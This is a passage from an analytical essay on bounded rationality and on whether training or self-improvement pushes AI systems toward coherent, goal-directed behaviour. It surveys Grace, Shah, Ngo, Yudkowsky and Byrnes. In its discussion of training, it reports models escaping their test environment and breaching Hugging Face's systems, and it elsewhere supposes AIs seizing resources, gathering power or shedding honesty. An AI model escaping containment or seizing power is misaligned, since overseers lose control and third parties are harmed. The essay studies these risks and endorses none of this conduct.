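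We could instead call a choice rational if it wins on average, given what the agent knew. This deals with the lottery and the hotel but not with Newcomb's problem, because the two sides disagree about which average to use and the definition doesn't specify one. One-boxers win if we compare everyone who takes one box with everyone who takes both, but two-boxers win if we compare people whose closed boxes have the same contents.

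A predictor could also reward people for how they think rather than what they choose. Suppose it gives a million dollars to everyone who decides by picking the option that comes first in the alphabet. They will be rich, but it would be odd to conclude that alphabetical order is a good guide to what to do. Defenders of functional decision theory usually set such cases aside as unfair and ask only that an agent do well when its rewards depend on its behaviour. That is sensible, but it means that winning is evidence of rationality only under certain conditions, and we need an independent idea of rationality to specify them.

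The definition would also make the weak rationality assumption useless for prediction. If "rational" meant "successful", we could infer from an agent's rationality that it will succeed, but not what it will do. We would still need a theory of rational choice to work out which actions succeed.

### Whole plans and single acts

None of these cases gives an agent a reason to choose a worse plan when it can see a better one. The father takes the drug because it gives his family the best chance of surviving. The slave learns to ignore threats because a 99 per cent chance of freedom is better than slavery. The weak rationality assumption still holds if we apply it to whole plans or to the choice of a disposition, and it helps explain why someone would want to be angry, trustworthy or briefly mad.

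People disagree about single acts because the assumption compares an act only with the options open to the agent, and it is disputed which options those are. When the man from the desert gets home, he can keep his £100, and if we consider only what he can do at that moment, keeping it is better. But he could never have got home as someone who would keep the money, because the driver would have known he wouldn't pay. The same problem came up with the dealer and his hundred tickets, where the resolute chooser carries out its plan even when it would now prefer something else.

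To predict what such an agent will do, we need to know when it makes its choice, what it can bind itself to, and how well others can foresee its behaviour. If the stranger in the desert couldn't tell an honest man from a liar, she would treat them the same, and the honest man would be £100 poorer. Timing matters even to someone who never changes his mind about Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist who hears about the boxes the day before the prediction should do whatever he can to make sure he takes only one, but he should take both if he first hears about them the day after.

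## Is full consistency worth its cost to a limited mind?

Most of the agents described so far could work out the consequences of their choices without using up time or other resources. Real agents have limited time, memory and information, and thinking about one choice leaves them less time for others. They may therefore achieve their goals better if they leave some of their beliefs and preferences inconsistent. The economist Herbert Simon put such limits at the centre of the theory of choice in 1955. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace the perfect rationality of "economic man" with behaviour that suits the information and computing power organisms really have.

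### Too many combinations

The psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, imagine someone who knows 150 people and has twenty beliefs about each of them. To compare every belief with every other, she would have to check 3,000 × 2,999 / 2 = 4,498,500 pairs. At one second a pair, this would take her about 156 eight-hour days. (They put it at more than six years, but their own numbers give the shorter time.)

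Checking every pair of beliefs would also miss some conflicts. The self-proclaimed great cook with the overcooked eggs holds three beliefs that conflict, though any two of them are consistent. A set of 3,000 beliefs contains about 4.5 billion groups of three. If a conflict can involve any number of beliefs, each new belief doubles the number of groups to check. With only 100 beliefs, a computer that checked a billion groups a second would need about 40 trillion years. Better methods avoid most of this work in many cases, but no known method is fast in every case.

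Expected utility raises the same difficulty. An agent unsure about thirty yes-or-no questions faces about a billion ways the world might be, and the formula has a term for each. Bales cites Iris van Rooij and colleagues, who argued in 2018 that exact maximisation is intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail. "Intractable" means that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that faster computers hardly help.

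Van Rooij's group and another led by Peter Bossaerts argued that an agent can't escape the problem by only behaving as if it had solved it, because an agent that always chose that way must have solved it somehow. But how hard the problem is depends on the agent's goals. The twitching robot, for example, maximises a utility function without calculating anything. The result matters for agents whose success depends on many facts in combination, such as an airline planning its routes. Bales points out that even these agents could describe the world more coarsely, settle for an approximation, or maximise only in the situations they are most likely to meet. However, Arkes and colleagues note that for some networks of beliefs even approximate answers are intractable.

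### When a simple rule does better

A shortcut sometimes gives the same answers as a fuller calculation. Suppose someone wants to judge which of two cities is larger from four clues, such as whether each city has an airport. She could give the clues weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 and add them up. Or she could check the clues in order of importance and stop at the first one that favours either city, a rule that Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein called "take the best". The two methods always agree, because each weight is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones. Arkes and colleagues cite a study of 51 environments in which at least one of three conditions that guarantee such agreement held in 90 to 97 per cent of comparisons.

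With little data, the simple rule can even be more accurate. The average squared error of a prediction has two parts, apart from unavoidable noise:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and variance is the error that comes from the particular data one happens to see. Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 10/*n* after *n* observations, while a complex rule has no bias but a variance of 90/*n*. After ten observations, the simple rule's squared error is 2² + 1 = 5 and the complex rule's is 9. The two are equal at twenty observations, and after a hundred the simple rule's error is 4.1 and the complex rule's is 0.9. So this is an argument for simple rules only while data are scarce.

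If someone always uses the same clues in the same order, "take the best" never produces a cycle, so it isn't yet an argument for inconsistency.

### Three cars and two cereals

Cycles can appear when someone tries to improve a rule like this. In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes a person choosing between three automatic cars.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
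|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

A buyer who always put price first would choose a much more dangerous car to save a dollar. It seems better to ignore price differences of less than $1,000 and compare safety instead. But a buyer who does this can choose car A over car B and B over C for safety, and then choose C over A because C is $1,200 cheaper. Thorstad argues that this buyer's decisions are better than the strict buyer's, though less consistent.

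She could remove the cycle with hardly any more thought by treating each star as worth $500, so that A counts as costing $17,000, C $17,300 and B $17,350. The example therefore doesn't show that she needs to be inconsistent. The case for accepting inconsistency to save effort is more convincing when there are dozens of features, or when learning about them costs money. Even then, a simple rule needn't be inconsistent. In *Measurements of Rationality*, only 40 per cent of people who used a rule like the strict buyer's had transitive preferences, but people who looked for an option that was good enough were as consistent as those who weighed everything.

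Thorstad gives a better example. A shopper carefully compares two cereals, picks Mighty Muesli, and keeps buying it out of habit until something prompts her to compare them again. Meanwhile its boxes shrink and its price rises. One week she buys the muesli even though Good Granola is ten cents off. The next week she compares them again and buys the granola, even though the muesli is now ten cents off. Neither her tastes nor the cereals have changed that week, so her choices conflict. She could have stayed consistent by never comparing them again, but then she would have kept buying the worse cereal. Comparing them carefully every week would have taken a lot of time.

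Consistency could make beliefs less accurate, even though a proof seems to show the opposite. The proof applies to the person who gives a coin a 60 per cent chance of heads and a 70 per cent chance of tails. We can measure his error by squaring the distance between each belief and the truth, then adding the squares. His error is 0.4² + 0.7² = 0.65 if the coin lands heads and 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45 if it lands tails. The nearest consistent beliefs, 45 and 55 per cent, are more accurate either way, with errors of 0.605 and 0.405. Thorstad accepts such results but points out that they compare finished beliefs and ignore the work of reaching them. The person might have learned more by examining the coin than by spending that time making his beliefs consistent.

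### Worms, flies and a bird with four minutes

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has argued that people can break the axioms more often than other animals because human minds are more complex. A pigeon choosing between two piles of grain may respond only to their size and distance, while a person choosing between two job offers may also care about who made them, what her friends will think, and what she turned down last year. As Bales explains the argument, preferences that respond to so many details are harder to keep consistent, and conflicts between them are more likely to go unnoticed.

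The evidence for such a pattern is mixed. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* reports no violations of transitivity. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that male flies rank females consistently and have more offspring as a result. But *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that a tiny worm violates a different consistency requirement. When the third option was neutral, about twice as many worms went to one chemical as to another. When the experimenters replaced the neutral option with a third chemical, which only about a tenth of the worms chose, the preference between the other two reversed. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* notes that violations of transitivity are fairly rare in data on people too.

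Some animal choices look inconsistent only because the observer has left something out, such as how hungry the animal was. The biologists John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston built a model of foraging in which natural selection favours choices that look irrational. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* reports that, in this model, an animal that gets food at the highest possible rate can violate transitivity and can change its choice between two foods when a third appears. The model relies on the fact that food available now may not be available later.

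In a simplified example, a bird has four minutes to feed. A snail gives it 10 units of energy and takes four minutes to eat. A fly gives 4 units and takes one minute, but will escape unless the bird eats it at once. A fig gives 11 units, takes three minutes, and stays where it is.

- Given the snail and the fly, the bird eats the snail, because 10 is more than 4 and it doesn't have time for both.
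- Given the fly and the fig, it eats the fly and then the fig, for a total of 15.
- Given the fig and the snail, it eats the fig, because 11 is more than 10.

The bird takes the snail over the fly, the fly over the fig, and the fig over the snail. When all three are available, it eats the fly first, even though it would choose the snail over the fly if there were no fig. Yet its preferences between whole meals form an ordinary ranking, from 15 units down to 4. A bird that chose its first bites by a fixed ranking of the three foods would get less food and probably raise fewer chicks.

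An earlier model by Houston, McNamara and Steer, which Arkes and colleagues describe, gives a similar result for survival. An animal uses one unit of energy in each period, can store forty, and starves at zero. Patch A is safe and gives it two units half the time. Patches B and C give two units 55 and 75 per cent of the time, but each carries a 1-in-100,000 chance that a predator kills it. With reserves between 15 and 38, the animal survives best if it chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. These choices make sense if it will face the same two patches again later. If the patches are A and C, the animal can stay in A until it runs low, because C will refill its reserves quickly. B refills them so slowly that the animal has to leave A sooner.

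Both animals pursue a consistent aim perfectly, so neither model is evidence that real inconsistency is beneficial. The models do show that counting cycles in an animal's choices is a poor way to find out whether it defeats its own goals.

### Why boards still vote

Company boards provide a better example of real inconsistency. Bales describes a board on which Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Many boards still vote by majority, even though companies face fierce competition. Democracies can have similar cycles when governments change. Bales infers that these inconsistencies do little harm in practice or bring benefits that outweigh the harm.

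A cycle may do a board some harm. If the directors vote between two options and then put the winner against the third, whoever sets the order can decide the result. Z wins if they start with X against Y, and X wins if they start with Y against Z. But a board that avoided all cycles by letting one director decide everything would lose the other directors' knowledge and their check on her. Cycles may also be rare on real boards, in which case the boards' survival is little evidence of how much harm a cycle does.

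Bales also doubts that consistency offers much protection. An exploiter who could profit from an agent's cyclic preferences may never turn up, and one who does can use other methods. Employers exploit workers through economic power or threats of violence, fraudsters feed people false information, and skilled investors profit from those who know less about the market. These methods work even on someone whose preferences satisfy every axiom. An engineer with a year to protect an AI system might do better to improve its understanding of finance than to remove cycles from its preferences.

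Bales adds a drawback for an agent designing its successor. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it builds a consistent successor that prefers A to C, the successor will pay to swap C for A. The original agent would see this as paying to make things worse. Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh its benefits. He doesn't estimate either, though, and the balance would change if consistency became easy to achieve or exploiters became common.

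### What inconsistency costs people

Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence that inconsistency harms people. They found 107 articles on money pumps and similar arguments, but none described anyone being repeatedly exploited through cyclic preferences. They also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for cases where inconsistency had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The replies named ten studies, and only one seemed worth examining further.

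Preference reversals show how inconsistency can cost people money. One bet offers a 35-in-36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. Another offers an 11-in-36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people would rather play the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Suppose someone prices the safer bet at $3 and the riskier one at $5. A trader can sell her the riskier bet for $5, swap it for the safer one, which she prefers, and then buy that back for $3, leaving her with no bet and $2 less than she started with.

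Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, only four tested whether the reversals cost people anything. In one experiment, a third of choices were reversals at first, but the rate halved after three rounds of trading and fell below 5 per cent after nine. In another, all but two of 54 participants had stopped reversing their preferences after three rounds. So inconsistency cost people money when a trader exploited it, and they soon learned to avoid the loss. The failure to find money pumps elsewhere is weaker evidence because, as Arkes and colleagues acknowledge, hardly anyone had looked for the costs.

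They also cite an experiment with more than 800 people in which those who violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more on average, even after the researchers allowed for attitudes to risk. But these people may not have done better by their own goals, since they may have cared about more than money. Consistent beliefs may also be no more accurate than inconsistent ones. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. They found zero correlation between the consistency and accuracy of the academics' estimates, and the most consistent economist was the least accurate.

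Supermarket records show how inconsistent people are when nobody is trying to exploit them. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, calculated how much a trader could in theory have made from shoppers' inconsistencies. Suppose tea costs £2 and coffee £1 one month, and the prices swap the next. A shopper buys three packets of tea and one of coffee in the first month, then one of tea and three of coffee in the second. She spends £7 each time, although the other month's basket would have cost only £5. A trader could buy each basket in the month when it costs £5 and sell it to her for £7 in the other, making £4 from the £14 she spends, or 29 per cent.

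Echenique and colleagues applied this measure to two years of food purchases by 494 American households. About 80 per cent were inconsistent at some point, but the typical amount a trader could have taken from them was only about 6 per cent of spending, or $12.80 for a household that spent $213 a month, and no trader did take it. The records left out some discounts, and the researchers found that errors in the prices could explain the inconsistencies.

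The measure can also miss real waste. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) describes someone whose purchases are perfectly consistent, but who could have saved money by buying more when prices were lower. For example, someone might buy ten kilos of rice at £2 a kilo and five at £1, for a total of £25. Buying five at £2 and ten at £1 would have got him the same amount of rice for £20.

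A Dutch study links consistency to financial success. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave 1,182 adults 25 choices each. In each choice, people divided a budget between two accounts that were equally likely to pay out, at exchange rates that varied between choices. The average consistency score was 0.881 out of 1, which means that budgets would have had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove the inconsistencies. Household wealth was 15 to 19 per cent higher where the person in charge of the finances scored one standard deviation higher, after allowing for income, education and occupation. Adding attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan hardly changed the difference.

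This correlation can't show that becoming more consistent would make anyone richer, or that poorer households lost their money through inconsistent choices. Careful people who are good with numbers might both score well and save more, and managing a lot of money might be good practice for the consistency test. When the researchers accounted for scores on a short reasoning test, the link with wealth became somewhat weaker.

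It is also unclear whether the score measures a general ability. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a similar test to 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China and compared the results with two years of their meat and vegetable purchases (*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*). Customers who were more consistent in the test were not more consistent in their purchases.

### Is a cheap lapse self-defeating?

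Someone who loses a penny hasn't defeated her own goals if avoiding the loss would have taken time and effort worth a pound to her. Several theories of rationality build on this idea. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, quote a definition of computational rationality as finding the decisions with the highest expected utility "while taking into consideration the costs of computation". They also describe bounded optimality, which requires an agent to do at least as well as any other agent with the same computing resources. Psychologists call a closely related approach resource rationality.

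We can apply it to the cereal shopper. Suppose a careful comparison costs her 50p worth of time. In the week when she makes it she buys the better cereal, but in each later week her habit costs her 2p more than the week before, so she loses 0p, 2p, 4p and so on. If she compares the cereals every *n* weeks, her average weekly cost in pence is

50/*n* + (*n* − 1).

This is 50p if she compares the cereals every week and about 13p if she compares them every seven weeks, which is the best she can do. So her best plan is one that she knows will often leave her with the worse cereal. She doesn't knowingly choose the worse cereal in any given week, because she would have to compare them to find out which was worse.

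The theory predicts that if an app cuts the cost of comparing to 9p, she will compare every three weeks instead of every seven. If she has the app, knows how to use it and still waits seven weeks, the effort of thinking doesn't explain her habit. The experiments on preference reversals fit the theory fairly well, since people corrected their inconsistencies once a trader made them expensive and easy to notice.

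But we can use the theory to excuse any mistake if we infer the effort of thinking from the behaviour we want to explain. We can always suppose that avoiding the mistake would have taken more effort than it was worth. This is like inventing a utility function for the twitching robot, except that we invent the effort instead of the goal. To rule this out, we need to measure the effort independently, for example by timing people or counting a computer's operations. The man singing on the windowsill of the burning hotel already knows that the window is his only way out, so the effort of thinking can't excuse him.

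A limited agent also faces a regress, because working out how much thought a decision deserves takes thought, and so does deciding how long to spend on that. The agent has to stop somewhere and use a rule it hasn't checked. That rule may come from evolution, habit or a designer, and it may suit the world it developed in better than the agent's current one.

### The losses that limited agents avoid

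It is too strong to say that capable agents avoid every sure loss. A more defensible claim is that they tend to avoid losses that are large by their own standards, that they can foresee, and that they can avoid cheaply. Roughly, it is worth correcting an inconsistency if

*N* × *q* × *L* > *C*,

where *N* is the number of occasions on which it could matter, *q* is the chance of a loss on each occasion, *L* is the size of the loss, and *C* is the cost of finding and correcting the fault.

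An agent may reasonably tolerate an inconsistency for years and then promptly correct it when the risk rises. Suppose an inconsistency could cost someone £1,000 once a year for ten years, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year. The expected loss over the ten years is £1, so it isn't worth spending £50 to correct it. If a swindler finds out and the chance rises to 1 in 10, the expected loss becomes £1,000 and the correction is worth £50.

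The agent must also be able to foresee the loss. If it doesn't know about the swindler, it won't correct the fault, however much it stands to lose. Greater computing power lowers *C*, which makes more corrections worthwhile. But an agent that uses that power on more complicated problems may acquire new inconsistencies as it removes old ones.

On this view, an agent that wants money and remembers how much it had yesterday will probably stop paying to swap fruit in a circle long before its dollar runs out. But if it has cyclic preferences among three car models and buys a car every ten years, it may never notice the cycle.

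## Do training and self-improvement make AI systems more consistent?

Cyclic preferences can provably lose an agent money, but the agent will keep them unless something finds and removes the fault. An AI system might repair itself, or its training might penalise the fault. Developers and customers might keep the systems that work and drop the rest. One AI system might also design the next without the fault. These routes remove different faults and depend on different assumptions, though writers often treat them as a single pressure towards coherence.

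### Would a machine repair itself?

Omohundro expected AI systems to become more consistent mainly by repairing themselves. A system that can change its own program benefits from each improvement in every later decision, so even a small gain could justify a lot of work. He also expected such a system to do better than evolution, which removes a weakness only after it has begun to do harm. For example, evolution had not removed some birds' tendency to attack shiny car bumpers, because bumpers were too recent. A system that could study its own design might find its weaknesses before anyone exploited them. Omohundro thought it would end up writing its goals down as an explicit utility function.

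In a 2014 paper on famous predictions about AI, Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues thought Omohundro had made a strong case that an AI system could turn itself into a utility maximiser through changes that each served its original goal. They were less persuaded that most systems would do this.

Their counterexamples were people, few of whom try to become utility maximisers. Some even avoid becoming cleverer, like the Puritan John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit made people fitter to act for Satan. If AI systems can have any motive that people have, some might be just as uninterested in changing themselves in these ways. This evidence is limited, though, because people can't edit their own brains and we don't know what they would do if they could.

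Armstrong and his colleagues also gave reasons why an agent that could rewrite itself might decline to. A utility maximiser will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in something the function includes. Suppose a household robot wants tidy rooms but also cares about the children's drawings on the floor, though it has never spelled this out. If its new utility function includes clear floors but not drawings, the robot will throw the drawings away. A robot that knew it didn't fully understand its own values might leave them as they were.

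They added that an agent may be exploitable in theory but lose very little in practice. A utility maximiser would object to losing a penny it could have kept, but an agent deciding whether to become one isn't a maximiser yet and may not mind. This is a serious problem for the argument from self-repair, because the agent has to judge the repair by the preferences it has beforehand.

### A successor without the cycle

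Bales considers an agent with cyclic preferences that designs its successor. Suppose this agent is the fruit trader, who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, each by at least a cent. A consistent successor must rank the three fruits, and each of the six possible rankings reverses at least one of the trader's preferences. Three rankings reverse one preference, and the other three reverse two.

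Suppose the trader chooses the ranking apples, bananas, cherries. Nobody can lead this successor in a circle, which saves three cents each time someone would have tried. But if it has cherries and someone offers it an apple for a cent, it will accept. The trader likes cherries better than apples by at least a cent, so it sees this as a loss of at least two cents, one in money and one in fruit. Let *q* be the number of full circles the trader expects someone to offer, and *r* the number of times it expects someone to offer the successor an apple for its cherries and nothing more. By the trader's present preferences, the repair can be worth making only if

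3*q* > 2*r*.

If there is one full circle for every ten single offers, the repair saves three cents and costs at least twenty.

The trader could also keep all three preferences and add a rule against taking any fruit it likes less than one it has already given up. It starts with an apple and pays a cent for cherries. It then refuses the banana, because it has given up an apple and prefers apples to bananas. It ends up with cherries, which are worth at least a cent more to it than the apple. This resembles Thornley's rule for agents with preferential gaps, except that the trader must turn down a banana it prefers to its cherries. An agent that wants to stop losing money may therefore do so without making its preferences consistent.

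### A force towards having goals

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends a weaker claim than Omohundro's. Grace accepts Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function, but she thinks people have concluded too much from it. In her view, coherence arguments can show that some kinds of behaviour are more likely without ruling any out. She also argues that an agent's consistency depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on those an observer could invent for it.

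Her example is an assistant program that agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 a week for an evening-only membership, when the original $5 one had no such limit. The program's goal may have been exactly that series of deals. But if its goals are to get its owner a good membership and save her money, and it weights them differently each time it compares two offers, it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards. If it can notice this and change itself, it has a reason to do so.

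To explain how preferences can differ from behaviour, Grace describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy sitting there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but we should expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

Grace guesses that an agent which reforms its preferences will usually stay close to where it started. If it was indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will more probably settle on twelve than start to value one particular sequence of swaps or something unrelated. It will also waste less, and so have more effect on the world. She compares an inconsistent agent to a company that keeps changing its chief executive, trying to expand into textiles one week and cutting everything outside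 its main business the next. She concludes that becoming more consistent tends to make an agent more goal-directed, and so at least slightly more dangerous.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this tendency is. In hundreds of thousands of years, it hasn't made people consistent in problems like Allais's. She also says in a footnote that it isn't clear to her that a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform. This doubt matters for the fruit trader, because every consistent successor it could build would sometimes act against its present preferences.

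### Weak goals and health points

Shah replied that Grace had misunderstood what he was arguing against. He had argued that we can't infer that a system has goals from its intelligence alone. He thinks the argument for consistency works if we assume that the system cares about something fairly simple.

In the discussion that followed, Grace distinguished having goals weakly from having them strongly. A system has goals weakly if it has some drive towards something, at least sometimes, and strongly if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that it makes sense to argue from weak goals to strong ones. They also agreed that the force probably doesn't exist for systems with no goals at all, and that its strength elsewhere is unclear. Shah doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals even weakly. He thought it questionable at best that GPT-3, the language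 model OpenAI released in 2020, cared about anything. Grace then wrote a summary for AI Impacts, claiming only that there is some pressure towards coherence in systems that already have goals, and Shah approved it.

Ngo's more basic objection was that nobody knows what it means for a real machine to be a utility maximiser, not that Grace's claim was false. He compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. We could prove theorems about health points, such as that more are always better, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that a real person has a certain number of health points. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that a good theory of health points would still help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that it might, but said that someone who tried to build an artificial liver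 with as many health points as possible would lose sight of what makes a liver healthy.

This objection weakens Grace's appeal to an agent's real preferences. In the gym example we are told the program's preferences, but someone would have to discover those of a trained neural network. Ngo points out that Grace's tentative definition of a preference relies on what the system tends to do across a range of circumstances. The argument from training can avoid this problem, because a grader can mark down wasteful behaviour without knowing the system's preferences.

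### When does training punish going in circles?

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and the training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a comment under Shah's essay, Yudkowsky argued that almost any training which grades later outcomes will penalise strategies that go round in circles. He argued that evolution did the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if their desires were ranked. We can imagine an agent with an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but he thought training would eliminate that preference.

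The comment is more than seven years newer than the essay. In it, Yudkowsky cites the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example of the argument working in practice. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and compromised some of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion only the week before, so the comment and its replies must date from July 2026 or later.

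The agents in that case took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. They were unlikely to succeed if they kept undoing their own work, so the case supports Yudkowsky's claim about wasteful behaviour. But it concerns a single operation and doesn't show whether the same models have consistent preferences across different tasks.

How strongly training discourages a loop depends on how the grader scores it. Suppose a system gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit of a maze, and the reward shrinks by 1 per cent with each step. A needless loop of ten steps cuts the reward by about 10 per cent (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), so training will favour a route without it. If the reward doesn't shrink and there is no time limit, the loop doesn't affect the reward, so training doesn't discourage it.

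A badly designed reward can even encourage circling. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist that they had trained to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for getting nearer but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. To see why, suppose it earns 1 point for every metre it moves towards the goal. A lap that takes it five metres away and five metres back earns 5 points, and it can ride as many laps as it likes. If it also lost a point for every metre it moved away, each lap would earn

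−5 + 5 = 0.

The original scoring rule is like an agent with cyclic preferences, and the cyclist is like a trader who exploits such an agent. The cyclist was consistent, since riding in circles earned it points efficiently. So training can remove circular behavior that a grader penalizes, but it can also teach circular behavior that a grader rewards.

### A stock market for funny numbers

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, replied that Yudkowsky's argument needs both a reason to think that outcomes matter to the system and the claim that, if they do, a very capable system will seek things like survival and resources. Byrnes accepted training as a good reason for the first. He noted that companies already use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the training process scores answers that it can check. But he complained that Yudkowsky had tended in his earlier writings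 to assume that outcomes matter to the system rather than argue for it.

Byrnes illustrated the gap with a class of teenagers playing a stock market game with pretend money. They don't care how much money they finish with, but they want the share prices to show their favourite funny numbers, such as 69 or 666. So the market will be full of easy profits that nobody takes, and the theorems about avoiding losses won't predict its prices.

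Another commenter objected that players like this would quickly run out of money and leave the market to people who trade coherently. Suppose a pupil starts with $1,000 and wants to raise the price of a $60 share to $69. He buys shares at $69 and has to sell them at $60, so he loses $9 on each. After 104 shares he has $64 left, too little to buy another at $69, so he can't move the price any more.

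That would happen if some of the other players wanted money, or traded as if they did. Byrnes stipulated that nobody in the class wants it, although chance differences in how they trade might still make some richer and give them more influence over prices. Even then, the pupil who lost all his money hasn't necessarily defeated his own goals. He may think the money well spent if he wanted to see 69 on the screen for a minute, though he should have budgeted if he wanted to keep it there all week.

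This pupil loses money in the market, but what he wants doesn't change. AI training, however, changes the system itself, as if the pupil came back after each bad day slightly less interested in funny numbers. So Yudkowsky's claim is more plausible for AI training than for the classroom. But this works only because somebody decided to score the players by their money, which is the sort of premise Byrnes wanted people to state.

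The two sides also argued about whether "coherence arguments" covers the argument from training. The wording matters less than the kind of evidence, because the argument from training relies on a forecast of how companies will train their systems, which could be wrong even if every theorem about rational choice is correct. Since writing *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah has come to think that deep reinforcement learning is more likely to produce general AI. He therefore finds it more likely that powerful systems will be goal-directed, though he still doesn't think it's clear that such training leads to goals.

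### What developers and customers keep

Developers may have reasons to correct an AI system that have nothing to do with whether it is consistent. Grace imagines an AI that values red balls more on Tuesdays. Its owner has refused to pay $13 for a red ball, and on Tuesday the AI buys her one for $15. The AI's preferences don't conflict, because a red ball on Tuesday can count as a different good from a red ball on Wednesday. But the owner and her AI together have done worse than they could have, so she has a reason to change it. Developers who respond to complaints like hers will bring a system closer to what its users want, but whether this also makes it more consistent depends on how consistent the users are.

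Competition between companies may remove small faults slowly. Suppose two investment firms start with the same amount, and one grows by 7 per cent a year while the other grows by only 6 per cent because its AI trades inconsistently. After thirty years the better firm has about a third more money, but the other is still in business and nearly six times its original size. Competition works faster where customers can easily switch, or where a rival can find the fault and exploit it.

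### Could a system come to care only about outcomes?

A system may care about other things besides outcomes. For example, a person might want to win an election and also not want to lie during the campaign. In 2025 Byrnes discussed two reasons why advanced AI might lose preferences like the one against lying. First, an AI that will do anything to get results may outcompete one that won't. Second, as a single AI reflects on its preferences, the ones about outcomes might displace the others.

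One of his readers explained how this might happen when an AI builds its successor. If the AI wants more people to live, it has a reason to build a successor that wants the same, because the successor will then save more lives. But if it only objects to committing murder *itself*, it needn't care whether the successor shares that objection. The reader compared this to someone who hates picking up insects but may be happy to build a robot that doesn't mind.

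Another reader replied that integrity isn't like disgust, because an honest person who agreed to build an honest successor would either try to do it properly or admit that she wouldn't. Instructions like these could pass a preference about conduct from one system to the next, but only if the first system was honest enough to follow them.

Byrnes suggested that some preferences fall in between. An AI that wants a certain person to end up with power might lock him up somewhere safe, gather power for itself, and hand it over at the end. It couldn't do that if it wanted him to keep power the whole time. Either goal can pass to a successor equally easily, since both are about the world and not about who acts. So an AI that passed on only the goals its successor could help with wouldn't necessarily end up caring only about the distant future.

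None of this makes such a system inconsistent. The candidate who wants to win without lying can still rank her options consistently. Training might make an AI more consistent or remove its scruples without doing both. Byrnes strongly expects powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But he adds that no airtight theorem proves it must, and he thinks this gap matters for people trying to make AI safe.

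### Convergent rationality and its exceptions

In 2019 David Krueger, a co-author of Leike's paper on reward modelling, discussed a broader idea he called "convergent rationality". On this view, sufficiently capable AI systems tend to become rational, goal-directed agents even if nobody designed them that way. He suspected that many disagreements about the risks of AI result from different views on whether this is true.

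Game-playing programs don't fit this argument easily. A commenter on Shah's essay pointed out that chess and Go programs became superhuman without ever trying to shut down other programs on the same computer to get more memory. Krueger answered that a chess program may not be fully goal-directed, or may have a limited understanding of the world. Building an agent whose goals concern only what happens in the game seemed easy to him, but he wasn't satisfied with anyone's understanding of why it is easy.

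Another commenter gave a hypothetical example of a chess program that accidentally learns to shut down other programs. If its search fills the computer's memory, the operating system may close other programs to make room. The chess program can then search further and win more often, so training reinforces the habit of filling the memory early. It would have no information about the other programs. An observer who saw the program taking resources might conclude that it had become a more rational agent, when it had only learned a useful habit.

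Wei Dai, who has written widely on decision theory and AI, listed ways a heavily optimised agent could still be incoherent. One is that no training process can cover every situation, so an agent may behave consistently in familiar situations and inconsistently in new ones. Dai noted that with broad enough training, the agent might instead learn to maximise expected utility explicitly and keep doing so in new situations, although what it would want there could be very hard to predict. Another possibility is that developers optimise an agent to use little computing power, in which case leaving some inconsistencies in place may take less computing power than removing them.

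Yudkowsky had allowed for exceptions like these in an earlier essay on why highly optimised agents should look coherent. He wrote that if some process could produce a very advanced agent while overlooking a particular kind of incoherence, the agent might keep that incoherence.

### How much can each route support?

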